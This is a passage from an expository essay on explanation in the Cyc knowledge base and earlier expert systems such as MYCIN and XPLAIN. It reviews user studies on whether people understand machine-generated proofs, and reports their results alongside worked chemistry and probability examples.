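5. It makes people happy to find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant, so the parent is happy.
6. People smile when something makes them happy, so the parent is smiling.

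A reader who doubts the answer can look for a step to reject. For example, they might object to step 6 because some people cry when they are happy, without disputing the other five steps. Whoever maintains the knowledge base would then know which rule to correct.

The underlying logic is also more precise than English. "Her first step" could mean her first step ever or her first since an operation. The formula in the example allows only the first reading, because it states that there was no earlier event in which she walked. According to Cycorp's glossary, each assertion has "one intended meaning" and an explicit context.

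### Four questions about an answer

*Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991), a review of explanation in expert systems, uses a car repair program to show how much explanations of the same answer can differ. The program concludes that a clogged fuel filter stopped the engine. It could cite its rule that a spluttering engine suggests a faulty filter. It could describe how a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor. Or it could describe its strategy of checking the fuel system before the engine's other systems because the symptoms suggested a fuel problem. Only the first explanation could come straight from a proof tree.

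For Cyc, it helps to separate four questions that a user might have:

| Question | In the example of the parent | Can a reader answer it from the proof tree? |
|---|---|---|
| What did the system use? | Which rules about parents and happiness did Cyc rely on? | Mostly, but not for steps done in program code |
| Does the conclusion follow? | Do those rules imply that the parent is smiling? | Yes, provided that no exception applies |
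| Why is the rule true? | Why do people smile when they are happy? | Only if Cyc derived the rule from deeper ones |
| Why this answer and not another? | Why smiling and not crying? | No |

### What did the system use?

Cyc gets much of its speed from specialised reasoning modules, pieces of code that each handle one kind of problem. One module solves quadratic equations, and another balances chemical equations. Cyc had 20 of these modules in 1989, more than 700 by the time Witbrock and colleagues described the system, and over 1,100 by 2023.

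Cyc also had a general theorem prover, which could in principle work on any problem. Lenat reports in a footnote that Cyc had used it as a last resort on over a million queries in a row, and that it timed out every time. Cycorp switched it off around 2013, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster. Cyc now depends entirely on the specialised modules, so it matters how their work appears in an explanation.

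When the reasoning behind a step is impractical or impossible to show, Cyc packages it as a single HL support. According to Cycorp's glossary page *HL support*, some HL supports are guaranteed to rest on ordinary assertions, so Cyc could in principle expand them. Others represent reasoning that programmers implemented in code, which has no CycL sentences for the templates to translate. Lenat and Marcus's claim of a "complete" trace is therefore true only if an entire program run can count as a single step.

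This isn't always a problem for the reader. One Halo question asked for a balanced equation for the reaction of phosphorus with oxygen. The answer is P₄ + 5 O₂ → 2 P₂O₅, and anyone can check it without knowing how the program found the numbers, by counting four phosphorus atoms and ten oxygen atoms on each side. It is much harder to check a module's report that no chain of links connects two things, because the reader would have to repeat the search.

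Lenat and Marcus also describe how Cycorp uses readable derivations to make Cyc faster. When Cyc gets the right answers in a new application but takes too long, staff show its reasoning to human experts and ask how they avoid such cumbersome steps. The experts' answers often lead to a new module, such as the one for balancing chemical equations. The experts evidently understood the derivations well enough to see the waste in them, though Lenat and Marcus don't say how much help they needed. The new module does the same work in code, so later explanations may contain fewer of the steps that the experts could read.

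A proof tree also doesn't explain why Cyc used one microtheory rather than another. Cyc can list several Jedi in its Star Wars microtheory and none in its real-world one, and both answers can have valid proofs. An explanation can include the microtheory's name, but whether it was the right one depends on what the user wanted to know. In a related point about confidential knowledge, Cycorp's overview says that two applications with access to different microtheories can answer the same question with very different proofs.

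### Does the conclusion follow?

A proof tree is best at showing individual inferences, and a reader can check each one about the smiling parent in a few seconds without any special knowledge. But almost all of Cyc's rules have exceptions, so Lenat and Marcus put "proof" in quotation marks and say that the result is a strong argument.

They also warn that errors become more likely when a chain is long and each step is only usually true. The effect can be large. It is true by definition that a daughter is a child, which leaves five rules in the example that could fail. If each of them held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold about 77% of the time. For a hundred rules that each held 99% of the time, the figure would be only 37%:

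```
0.95^5   = 0.77
0.99^100 = 0.37
```

The conclusion can still be true if a step fails, since the parent might be smiling for the camera. But a reader who finds each of a hundred lines convincing could easily overestimate how well the lines together support the conclusion.

The proof also omits exceptions that didn't apply. Lenat and Marcus use the rule that teachers are typically sedentary, with gym teachers as an exception. Suppose Cyc concludes that a Ms Lopez is sedentary at work. The conclusion is reasonable if the knowledge base includes the fact that she teaches maths, but if it doesn't include her subject, she could be a gym teacher. The supports could be identical in both cases: Ms Lopez is a teacher, and teachers are typically sedentary. The reader can't tell from "typically" whether Cyc had enough information to rule out the exceptions.

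### Why is the rule true?

William Clancey faced this question when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN, a Stanford expert system from the 1970s that identified infections and recommended antibiotics. MYCIN could print its rules in English whenever a user asked why it was requesting information. Clancey and his colleagues expected students to learn from those rules, and built a tutoring program called GUIDON around them. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, Clancey writes that the explanations could do surprisingly little for a student.

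One of MYCIN's rules was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient younger than 8. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls writing an essay in 1975 about why such a simple rule was so difficult to understand. The rule leaves out all of the reasoning behind it:

1. Tetracycline builds up in a child's growing bones and teeth.
2. This permanently discolours the teeth.
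3. Discoloured teeth are an undesirable change to the body.
4. So doctors should avoid giving tetracycline to young children.

MYCIN could give good advice without the reasons behind its rules, but a doctor may need them in an unusual case. Suppose an infection could kill a child and tetracycline would cure it. A doctor who knows that the rule against giving children tetracycline is there to prevent stained teeth may decide to break it, while one who knows only the rule can't tell whether the drug would be worse than the infection.

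Experts can't always supply the missing steps. Clancey found that physicians often couldn't explain why the rules they followed were correct, because the steps are the same for every patient and experts stop thinking about them. There is also no obvious place to stop adding detail. Explaining how the drug binds to bone, for example, would soon involve the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey argued that an explanation satisfies people once it reaches an idea they already have. Most people are content to hear that the drug discolours teeth, because they already know that black teeth are undesirable.

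*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) makes a similar argument about the Digitalis Advisor, an MIT program that recommended doses of the heart drug digitalis. Someone can bake a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. In the same way, a program can follow medical rules without containing the reasons for them, even though its designers needed those reasons to write it.

In 1979 Swartout had medical students and fellows use the Digitalis Advisor and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. The trials were informal and he didn't formally analyze the results, but the transcripts suggested three types of question. One type was about method, such as how the program calculated its target for the amount of the drug in the body. Another was requests for justification. For example, one user asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. The reason was that the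 patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis. A description of the program's steps would have included the reduction but not the medical reason for it.

Users also asked what the program's questions meant. One user didn't know how to answer when the program asked whether a patient's kidney function was stable, because the patient's kidneys were working abnormally but not getting any worse. This is a problem for Cycorp's principle that each assertion has one intended meaning, because a user can misread a term's English name even when the term has only one meaning in the knowledge base.

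Swartout's solution was to have a program, XPLAIN, write the expert system and record the reasons for what it wrote. XPLAIN started with two separate bodies of knowledge. One contained medical facts, for example that low potassium and digitalis each make it easier for other parts of the heart to take over its rhythm. The other contained general methods, such as looking for anything that makes a patient more sensitive to a drug and adjusting the dose. XPLAIN combined them into a specific instruction to reduce the dose of digitalis when potassium is low, and it could later use its record to explain the instruction. Swartout rebuilt major parts of the Digitalis Advisor this way, and by his own judgment the new explanations were superior.

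Cycorp would presumably answer both Clancey and Swartout by pointing to drill-down, which lets a user open any line of an explanation to see what supports it. Cyc could meet their objections better than MYCIN could, because it can store facts about drugs, bones and teeth in the same language as the rule about prescriptions. If Cyc had derived the tetracycline rule from such facts, a user could open the line stating the rule and see them.

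But drill-down can show only reasons that are in the knowledge base. If someone had entered the tetracycline rule directly, the user would find only who entered it and when. Clancey's experience with physicians suggests that this would happen often, since experts tend to think of the rule without the reasons.

Even a full set of reasons might justify less than it seems to. Clancey once saw an explanation of a rule as objective documentation of why the rule was correct, but by 1993 he called it a design rationale written after the fact. Such a rationale helps people understand why someone wrote the rule and how to improve it, but it doesn't prove that the rule is right.

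### Why this answer and not another?

The proof that the parent is smiling doesn't mention crying. Cyc might have looked for an argument that the parent was crying and found none, found one and judged it weaker, or never looked for one. The proof tree would be the same in each case.

MYCIN kept a record that could answer some questions of this kind. Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe it in *Methods for Generating Explanations* as a "history tree" of the rules MYCIN had tried in a consultation. The tree recorded whether each rule had succeeded and, if not, why it had failed. One rule identified bacteria as *Neisseria* if they were spherical and tested negative in a standard staining test. In a sample consultation, the bacteria tested negative but were rod-shaped. A doctor who suspected *Neisseria* could ask why MYCIN hadn't reached that conclusion and learn that the shape had ruled it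 out.

This was practical because MYCIN had only several hundred rules. Cycorp's staff can inspect Cyc's failed attempts with the inference browser, but printing them all for a user would produce a text much longer than the 16-page justifications from the Halo pilot.

Cyc's practice of weighing arguments for and against each answer is a better reply. Lenat and Marcus illustrate it with Fred, a Spaniard who lives in the city of Vitoria. Suppose that most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home but most people in Vitoria speak mainly Basque. Cyc then has these arguments:

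- Fred speaks mainly Spanish at home, because he is a Spaniard.
- Fred speaks mainly Basque at home, because he lives in Vitoria.
- Fred doesn't speak Basque at home, because few people do.

Cyc ranks the argument about Vitoria above the others because it is more specific. If it shows the user all three arguments and this ranking, the user can see why it answered "Basque" and not "Spanish", and which premise the answer depends on. Most people in Vitoria speak mainly Spanish at home, so anyone who knew the city could reject the top-ranked argument at once.

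This only works for answers that Cyc found an argument for. If Fred's family speaks Romanian at home and the knowledge base contains nothing about them, Romanian won't be on the list. Cyc also interrupts modules that take longer than they had estimated. An argument may therefore be missing because it doesn't exist, because Cyc lacked a fact or because the search ran out of time, and the list of arguments doesn't show which.

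A comparison also has to be about something the user cares about. *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (Moore and Paris, 1991) gives the example of a program that advises people on how to improve Lisp code. It recommends replacing the command SETQ with SETF. The two commands differ in many ways, but the explanation mentions only that SETF can assign values to more kinds of variable, because the goal was to make the code easier to maintain. To choose differences this way, Cyc would need the user's goal as well as the arguments for each answer.

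Users may also want to know why a system looked for an answer where it did. In MYCIN there was often no good reason, because it tried rules in the order people had entered them. A physician would usually consider common causes of a disease before unusual ones. Clancey and his colleagues therefore rebuilt MYCIN's rules as a new system, NEOMYCIN, which stored its strategies as explicit rules. In an example from Southwick, a user asks why it matters whether a patient was recently in hospital, and NEOMYCIN answers that it is looking into the patient's medical history to complete the picture.

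Cyc has explicit rules about strategy too, such as when to stop trying to prove a statement and try to disprove it instead. Cycorp estimates that Cyc spends about 10% of its time on such decisions. Cycorp's overview presents these rules as a way to reason faster, but Cyc could in principle also use them in explanations.

### Chemistry questions about the method

All three systems badly failed five of the Halo exam questions. Three of these were directly about strategy, or how chemists solve problems. The other two asked for a comparison, for instance between the 3 in HNO₃ and a 3 in front of HNO₃. The systems contained the chemistry relevant to the comparisons but had no method for working out similarities and differences.

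One of them, question 22 in the detailed-answer section, gave the acid constant (Ka) of phenol, a very weak acid. It asked for the pH of an extremely dilute solution, whether the result was acceptable and, if not, what might have gone wrong. The usual shortcut multiplies Ka by the concentration of the acid, C, and takes the square root:

```
Ka = 1.3 × 10^-10     C = 10^-5

Usual shortcut:
[H+] = √(Ka × C)      = √(1.3 × 10^-15)             = 3.6 × 10^-8     pH = 7.4

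Including the water:
[H+] = √(Ka × C + Kw) = √(1.3 × 10^-15 + 10^-14)    = 1.06 × 10^-7    pH = 6.97
```

Pure water has a pH of 7, and adding an acid can't raise it, so 7.4 must be wrong. The shortcut counts only the hydrogen ions from the phenol. Water produces some of its own, which the constant Kw accounts for. Chemists can usually ignore them, but in this solution they outnumber the ones from the phenol.

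A system could print every line of the shortcut without a mistake in logic or arithmetic, and a chemist would still notice that the pH was impossible. To explain the problem, the system would need the formula's assumptions, which the proof wouldn't contain unless someone had encoded them.

The free-form question about approximations also asked for a case where chemists would need to solve a quadratic equation. One example is a 0.01 molar acid with a Ka of 0.01. The shortcut gives a hydrogen ion concentration of 0.01 molar, which would mean that every acid molecule had split up. The quadratic equation gives about 0.0062 molar. Cyc's module for quadratic equations could solve this, but the solution alone wouldn't show a student why the shortcut had failed.

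The last of the three was the question about finding the strongest of several strong acids, which all look equally strong in water. A chemist would dissolve each one in a solvent that accepts hydrogen ions less readily than water does, and compare how far each acid splits up. The answer is a plan for an experiment, so there is no calculation to print.

The participants considered whether all five questions required a system to reason about its own procedures. They decided that the question about approximations was really about the methods of chemistry. This makes the problem easier to solve, because people can write down chemists' methods like any other knowledge. For the phenol problem, the method might be:

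1. Ignore the hydrogen ions from the water.
2. Calculate the concentration of hydrogen ions from the acid.
3. Check that it is much higher than 10⁻⁷, the concentration in pure water.
4. If it isn't, repeat the calculation with the water included.

A system that stored this method could explain that the shortcut had failed the check in step 3, and why the check was there.

Writing such methods takes a lot of work. Clancey reports that converting MYCIN's rules for NEOMYCIN took many hours of consultation with the people who wrote them, because the purpose of each rule was so hard to reconstruct. Some methods are reusable, though. Swartout found that most of the principles he wrote for sensitivity to digitalis would work for any drug. Reuse could save Cycorp a lot of effort within a field such as medicine, but a method for checking pH calculations won't help explain why an embassy counts as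 a government building.

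## Do people understand derivations like these when tested?

Researchers rarely tested whether Cyc's users understood its justifications, so most of the evidence comes from experiments with other systems that explain their reasoning. These experiments variously measured whether people liked an explanation, trusted an answer because of it, followed its steps or used it to catch an error. A person may do one of these without doing the others. Southwick warned that an explanation can make users happy with a conclusion without giving them the information they would need to refute it.

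### Trusting the answer

In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (1995), Ye and Johnson had 20 practising auditors evaluate the output of a simulated expert system for auditing. The system offered a trace of its reasoning, an account of its strategy, or the reasons behind its rules, much like the three explanations in Southwick's car repair example.

Ye and Johnson measured how the explanations changed the auditors' beliefs about the system's conclusions. Explanations could make the advice more acceptable, and those that gave the reasons behind the rules changed the auditors' attitudes most. Cyc usually explains its conclusions with traces, which may not be the most persuasive type of explanation.

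A less persuasive explanation isn't necessarily a worse one. Ye and Johnson expected their results to hold in other fields that resemble auditing, where decisions have serious consequences and are hard to check. Extra trust is riskiest in those fields because users have little besides the explanation to judge the advice by. The experiment measured whether auditors accepted the advice, which they could do without understanding it.

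### Liking the explanation

The closest match to Cyc's justifications comes from research on description logics, which are logical languages for stating how categories relate. OWL, a standard language for describing categories on the web, is based on them. When an OWL system reaches a surprising conclusion, it can list the smallest set of premises that implies it. But a reader may find each premise reasonable and still not see how they combine, so some systems also print the intermediate steps.

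Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues (2020), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, showed proofs of this kind to 16 university students who knew some logic. One proof concluded that there is no such thing as a cell culture. In plain English, it goes like this:

1. Every cell culture contains a cell, and contains only cells.
2. Every cell culture is a material object, and every material object contains an atom.
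3. So every cell culture contains an atom that is also a cell.
4. Every cell is a compound, and nothing is both an atom and a compound.
5. So nothing is both an atom and a cell.
6. So there are no cell cultures.

Each step follows, so at least one premise must be false. It is probably the claim in step 1 that a cell culture contains *only* cells, since the atoms inside the cells are also inside the culture. Whoever wrote the premise was presumably thinking only of things as big as a cell.

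Each student saw four proofs on different medical topics, each in a different format: a long or short tree in logical symbols, or a long or short text. The researchers produced the text by applying phrase templates to every step, much as Cyc does. For the short versions, they left out trivial steps and merged some others, roughly as better filters would have done for Cyc.

The students explained each proof aloud and rated its difficulty, then ranked all four at the end. They rated the short proofs as easier, whether they were trees or texts. These were the median ranks, where 1 is the easiest to understand:

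| Format | Median rank |
|---|---|
| Short tree | 1.5 |
| Long tree | 2 |
| Short text | 2 |
| Long text | 3.5 |

Long text, the format most like Cyc's output in the Halo pilot, came last. Students often found it long-winded and repetitive, which was also the chemistry professors' complaint. This result probably applies well to Cyc, because the text came from templates and the readers were educated non-logicians.

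Readers can rate a proof as easy without understanding it, so a logic expert watched the recordings to check. *In the Head of the Beholder*, by Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, covers this experiment and three later ones. It reports that the researchers excluded one participant who had rated the proofs as easy but hadn't understood them.

Shortening a proof can also make its individual steps harder. *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (2022) describes interviews in which 10 people who often work with description logics compared computer-generated proofs. In one comparison, six found a less detailed proof easier than a detailed one, one preferred the detailed proof, and three saw no difference. In another, seven said the easier steps were in a proof from the reasoning program Elk, which uses a fixed set of basic rules.

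### Following the steps

After the experiment with the 16 students, Alrabbaa's team recruited people online, without requiring any background in logic, and gave them questions with right and wrong answers:

| Study | Participants | Task | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | 101 | Decide which statements follow from a set of premises, and which could fill a blank in a proof tree | 16.0 out of 24 |
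| III | 173 | Choose a correct replacement for a step in a proof, or find the errors in a summary of it | 2.4 out of 12 |
| IV | 108 | Answer questions about simplified versions of the proofs from Study III | 2.3 out of 6 |

The score in Study II looks respectable, but each point came from a yes-or-no judgment, so someone who guessed every time would average 12.

The proofs in Study III used invented words because students in the first experiment had sometimes recognised an odd premise from what they knew about the topic, without looking at the proof. One sentence was "Every woal is munted only with luxis that are kakes."

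Study III compared trees with texts, and static versions with interactive ones. The interactive tree at first showed only the conclusion, and readers could click on any line to reveal what supported it. Cycorp's later interfaces similarly let users open and close steps. Scores did not differ significantly between any of the formats, although participants ranked the trees as more comprehensible than the texts.

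In *STL* (2023), an experiment on reading logical formulas, participants tended to prefer plain text to trees or raw formulas, so the preference for trees isn't universal either. Again, they didn't perform significantly better with any one format.

These results give little support to the idea that the Halo professors would have understood Cyc better if they could have clicked on its proofs. But they don't rule it out, because most participants in Study III scored so low that a real difference would have been hard to detect. About 61% of the participants had never worked with propositional logic, the simplest kind. Everyone was paid the same however long they took, and Alrabbaa and colleagues report that some people rushed through the larger studies in under 15 minutes.

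A heart surgeon using Cyc would presumably do better than 2.4 out of 12, because the surgeon has a reason to care about the answer and can check a claim about a valve from memory. The test's readers had no knowledge of woals to check claims against. But Cyc's proofs are harder in other ways. The researchers wrote the test proofs by hand, kept them fairly short, and used rules without exceptions, while a Cyc justification may run to many pages of rules that are only usually true.

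The layout of an explanation can also make it harder to follow. In *Comprehending Structured Proofs*, Fuller, Weber and colleagues studied how students read mathematical proofs in a format that includes summaries of the argument. Some students valued the summaries, but many complained that the proofs "jumped around" and made them look in several places to put the argument together. A Cyc user who opens one branch of a proof after another could have the same trouble.

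Programs can measure some features of a proof's layout. *The Shape of EL Proofs* (2025) compares proofs from three sets of inference rules on 1,573 reasoning tasks. Elk's proofs tend to use each premise soon after introducing it, which could help people reading them as text by giving them less to remember. Proofs from a textbook's rules have fewer levels, so readers scroll less when viewing them as trees. These are sensible guesses about readability, but Alrabbaa's results are a reason to test them on readers.

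Alrabbaa and colleagues hadn't compared full proofs with bare lists of their premises, but they expected that difference to matter more than the choice between trees and text. If readers did just as well with a list of the facts and rules, Cyc wouldn't need to print the intermediate steps, which make up most of the text in a long justification.

### How missed steps add up

A reader can understand most of the steps in a proof and still be unlikely to understand all of them. Suppose someone has a 90% chance of following each step, and each chance is independent of the others. To find the chance of following the whole proof, multiply 0.9 by itself once for each step:

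```
10 steps:    0.9^10  = 0.35
100 steps:   0.9^100 = 0.00003
```

If a reader has a 90% chance of following each step of a proof, independently of the other steps, they will follow a whole ten-step proof only about 35% of the time and practically never follow one with a hundred steps. To have a 90% chance of following all ten steps, they would need to follow each one about 99% of the time.

This calculation is about the reader, so it applies even if every rule in a chain is true. The earlier calculations for Cyc were about whether every rule holds.

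The assumption of independence is doubtful, though, partly because some people understand derivations better than others. Alrabbaa and colleagues also gave participants a general reasoning test, with tasks such as continuing a series of numbers. Scores on this test explained 30% of the variation in Study II and 13% in Study III, but didn't predict the results in Study IV.

Suppose half of all readers follow each step 98% of the time and the other half 82% of the time. The average is still 90%, but the result for ten steps is different:

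```
Stronger readers:   0.98^10 = 0.82
Weaker readers:     0.82^10 = 0.14
Average:                      0.48
```

So about 48% of readers would follow the whole proof, rather than 35%. Most of them would be stronger readers, and weaker readers would do much worse than either average.

Readers who get one step wrong also tend to get other steps of the same kind wrong. For example, description logics often use "only" in a way that surprises people: an empty shelf counts as holding only novels. A reader who doesn't know this could make the same mistake at every step that uses "only".

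However, readers probably understand long justifications less well than calculated, because the calculation assumes that they are as attentive at the last step as at the first. They are unlikely to be that attentive on page 16 of a justification.

The same arithmetic shows when shortening a proof helps. If someone merges ten steps into five and readers still follow each one 90% of the time, the chance of following the whole proof rises from 35% to 59%. But if the merged steps are harder and readers follow each only 81% of the time, the chance stays at 35%. Leaving out a step that readers don't need shortens the proof without making the remaining steps harder.

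### Catching an error

A reader can find out that a proof's conclusion is wrong without following the whole proof. Noticing that step 1 is false is enough to reject the proof about cell cultures. Someone could also follow all six steps, agree that each one is valid, and still not know which premise is false.

Some questions in Study III asked readers to find errors in a summary of the proof, but Alrabbaa and colleagues report one combined score for these and the other questions. Spotting that a summary doesn't match a proof is also a different skill from spotting a false premise, which takes knowledge of the subject. The readers had no such knowledge because the proofs used invented words.

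*Visualizing Inference*, an undated manuscript, describes a task closer to what a Cyc user might do. It involved ConceptNet, a common-sense knowledge base with roughly the same goals as Cyc. The researchers pointed out an obviously wrong assertion to five experienced computer users who weren't AI experts, and gave them 10 minutes to work out which other assertions might have led to it. In one of the manuscript's examples, the false assertion that a cup is a drink is connected to another, that a glass is a drink.

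Each participant did this once with a spreadsheet and once with an interactive graph of related assertions. All five preferred the graph, and perhaps felt more confident using it. But the researchers relied on the participants' own judgment of whether they had found useful suspects, so the result doesn't show which tool better helped them find the true cause.

The task would be easier in Cyc in one respect, because a Cyc proof tree lists every support, even if some supports hide a lot of reasoning. ConceptNet's method draws conclusions from similarities between concepts and doesn't produce a logical proof, so the participants had to search for possible causes of the wrong answer. But they also had an advantage over most Cyc users, because they already knew the answer was wrong.

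### What intelligence analysts needed

Intelligence analysts have to judge conclusions that they often can't check directly. KANI, a system from Battelle, Stanford University and IBM, was meant to help them by combining automatic reasoning with information extracted from documents. Cowell, McGuinness and colleagues (2006), in *Knowledge-Worker Requirements for Next Generation Query Answering & Explanation Systems*, describe what analysts required of its explanations. KANI's answers came with optional information of four kinds:

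- the sources behind the answer
- the assumptions it depended on
- a summary of the explanation
- an interactive justification, which the analyst could explore

Only the last of these is a derivation in the usual sense. Cyc's justification for its inference about the embassy attack in Ankara also contained sources and assumptions, but an analyst had to pick them out from the obvious steps.

Analysts could also view KANI's reasoning at several levels of abstraction and ask questions about it, according to Chappell and Cowell (2004). Cycorp's idea of showing a few key steps, and the rest on request, is similar, so Cyc's designers were probably right about what such users want. But a list of requirements doesn't show whether the explanations worked.

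Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong (2023) ran such a test with a different system, Pan, in *The Impact of System Transparency on Analytical Reasoning*. They recruited 10 analysts from the British police, National Crime Agency, military and prison service, and asked each to work out who probably owned a phone that had sent a known criminal the message "I'll buy the gun."

All 10 participants could see a graph of the people, phones and organisations behind each of Pan's answers. Five could also read a description of the goals and limits of each search. For example, Pan looked for the shortest chain of connections between two things, but only up to three links long. An analyst who didn't know this might conclude that two people were unconnected when the chain between them was longer than three links.

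The researchers recorded what the analysts said and counted correct and incorrect remarks. The analysts who could read the descriptions made correct remarks about the system at a higher rate and incorrect ones at a lower rate. They also took fewer pauses of more than three minutes. But they didn't understand the case itself significantly better, and all 10 analysts reached a plausible hypothesis.

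These results are only suggestive because each group had five people, and Pan retrieves connections instead of proving conclusions. Still, the experiment separates understanding how a system reached its answer from understanding the subject of that answer, which are easy to confuse in Cyc. A doctor could learn exactly how Cyc selected a patient without learning anything new about the patient. The helpful information in Pan was also about how the system searched and where it would stop, which a proof tree mostly leaves out.

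### Language models and formal proofs

Language models can write more natural English than Cyc's templates, so they could rewrite stilted justifications, but the new text might no longer be faithful to the proof. Cyc's templates can also mistranslate a formula, but someone can find the faulty template and fix it for every later proof.

Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues (2026), in *Explorable Proofs*, tested a different way of combining language models with formal proofs. They started with a mathematical proof that a person had written in English. One language model translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and another linked the lines of the two versions. Readers saw the English proof and could try it out on numbers of their choice.

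One of the theorems was that *x*² − 1 is not prime for any whole number *x* greater than 2. The reason is that *x*² − 1 equals (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1):

```
x = 4:   x² − 1 = 3 × 5 = 15   (not prime)
x = 3:   x² − 1 = 2 × 4 = 8    (not prime)
x = 2:   x² − 1 = 1 × 3 = 3    (prime)
```

A reader who moved a slider to 2 could see which part of the proof failed. The argument needs both factors to be greater than 1, but in this case one of them is 1, so the theorem has to exclude 2. Readers could also click on a claim to see which earlier steps it depended on and which later steps used it.

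#### Did readers understand more?

Sixteen computer science students used this tool for one pair of theorems. For another pair, they had an ordinary written proof and Google's Gemini chatbot, which they could ask anything. They had 15 minutes for each pair and afterwards answered questions from memory. A grader who didn't know which tool they had used scored the answers to four of the questions on each pair from 0 to 3:

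| Measure | Explorable proof | Proof and chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Average correctness of answers (0 to 3) | 2.59 | 1.67 |
| Steps put in the right position in a scrambled proof | 59% | 64% |
| Students who preferred it | 13 | 3 |

The difference in correctness was statistically significant, but the difference in ordering the steps was not. So the students seem to have understood the argument better without remembering its sequence any better.

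One question was about how to generalise a theorem. The theorem was that if you multiply four consecutive whole numbers and add 1, you always get a perfect square, such as 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 + 1 = 25. A typical student who had used the chatbot saw that the proof depended on a constant difference between two products, but assumed that the added number was always 1. A typical student who had used the explorable proof realised that the added number has to change with the spacing. For numbers two apart, for instance, it has to be 16:

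```
1 × 3 × 5 × 7 + 1  = 106   (not a square)
1 × 3 × 5 × 7 + 16 = 121 = 11²
```

This is a much better test than asking students whether the proof was clear, because they had to apply its idea to a case it doesn't cover. Students' opinions can be misleading. Kambhamettu and colleagues mention an earlier attempt to enhance written proofs, called "e-Proofs", which were annotated videos that showed how the statements in a proof depended on one another. Students liked them, but they didn't measurably improve comprehension.

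The comparison also suggests that fluent English on request isn't enough. Gemini could rephrase any step, and the students had ready-made prompts that asked it for worked examples, yet their answers were worse. They asked it only 2.8 questions on average, so more use might have changed the result.

#### Did the text stay faithful?

The language model wrote sentences with blanks for the numbers, and the tool filled the blanks with values from the Lean proof. The model therefore couldn't invent a value, but its sentences could still be misleading with the right values in them.

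The links between the steps were less reliable. In one proof that the researchers checked, the system correctly identified 19 of the 22 dependencies (86%). In another example, outside the experiment, the written proof factored *n*² − 1 into (*n* + 1)(*n* − 1), while the Lean proof replaced *n* with 2*k* + 1. Both methods are valid, but a reader who clicked on the written step would see a computer-checked argument that doesn't appear in the written proof.

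The researchers also revised their prompts several times before the materials for one of the two tasks were good enough, so the students saw proofs that people had prepared with some care. The theorems were also simple ones about numbers.

Some of this would be easier for Cyc because it already has the formal proof and a record of which steps depend on which. A model would only have to put the formulas into better English, and someone would have to check that each new sentence still meant the same as its formula.

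The students rated worked examples and the slider as the most useful features. For the man whose left atrium measured 4.5 centimetres, a Cyc interface could similarly let a doctor change the figure to 4.0 and see that it no longer exceeded the 4.2 centimetre cutoff. Cyc's rules about embassies or employment have no number to vary, so a user would instead change a fact, such as where someone lives, and run the query again.
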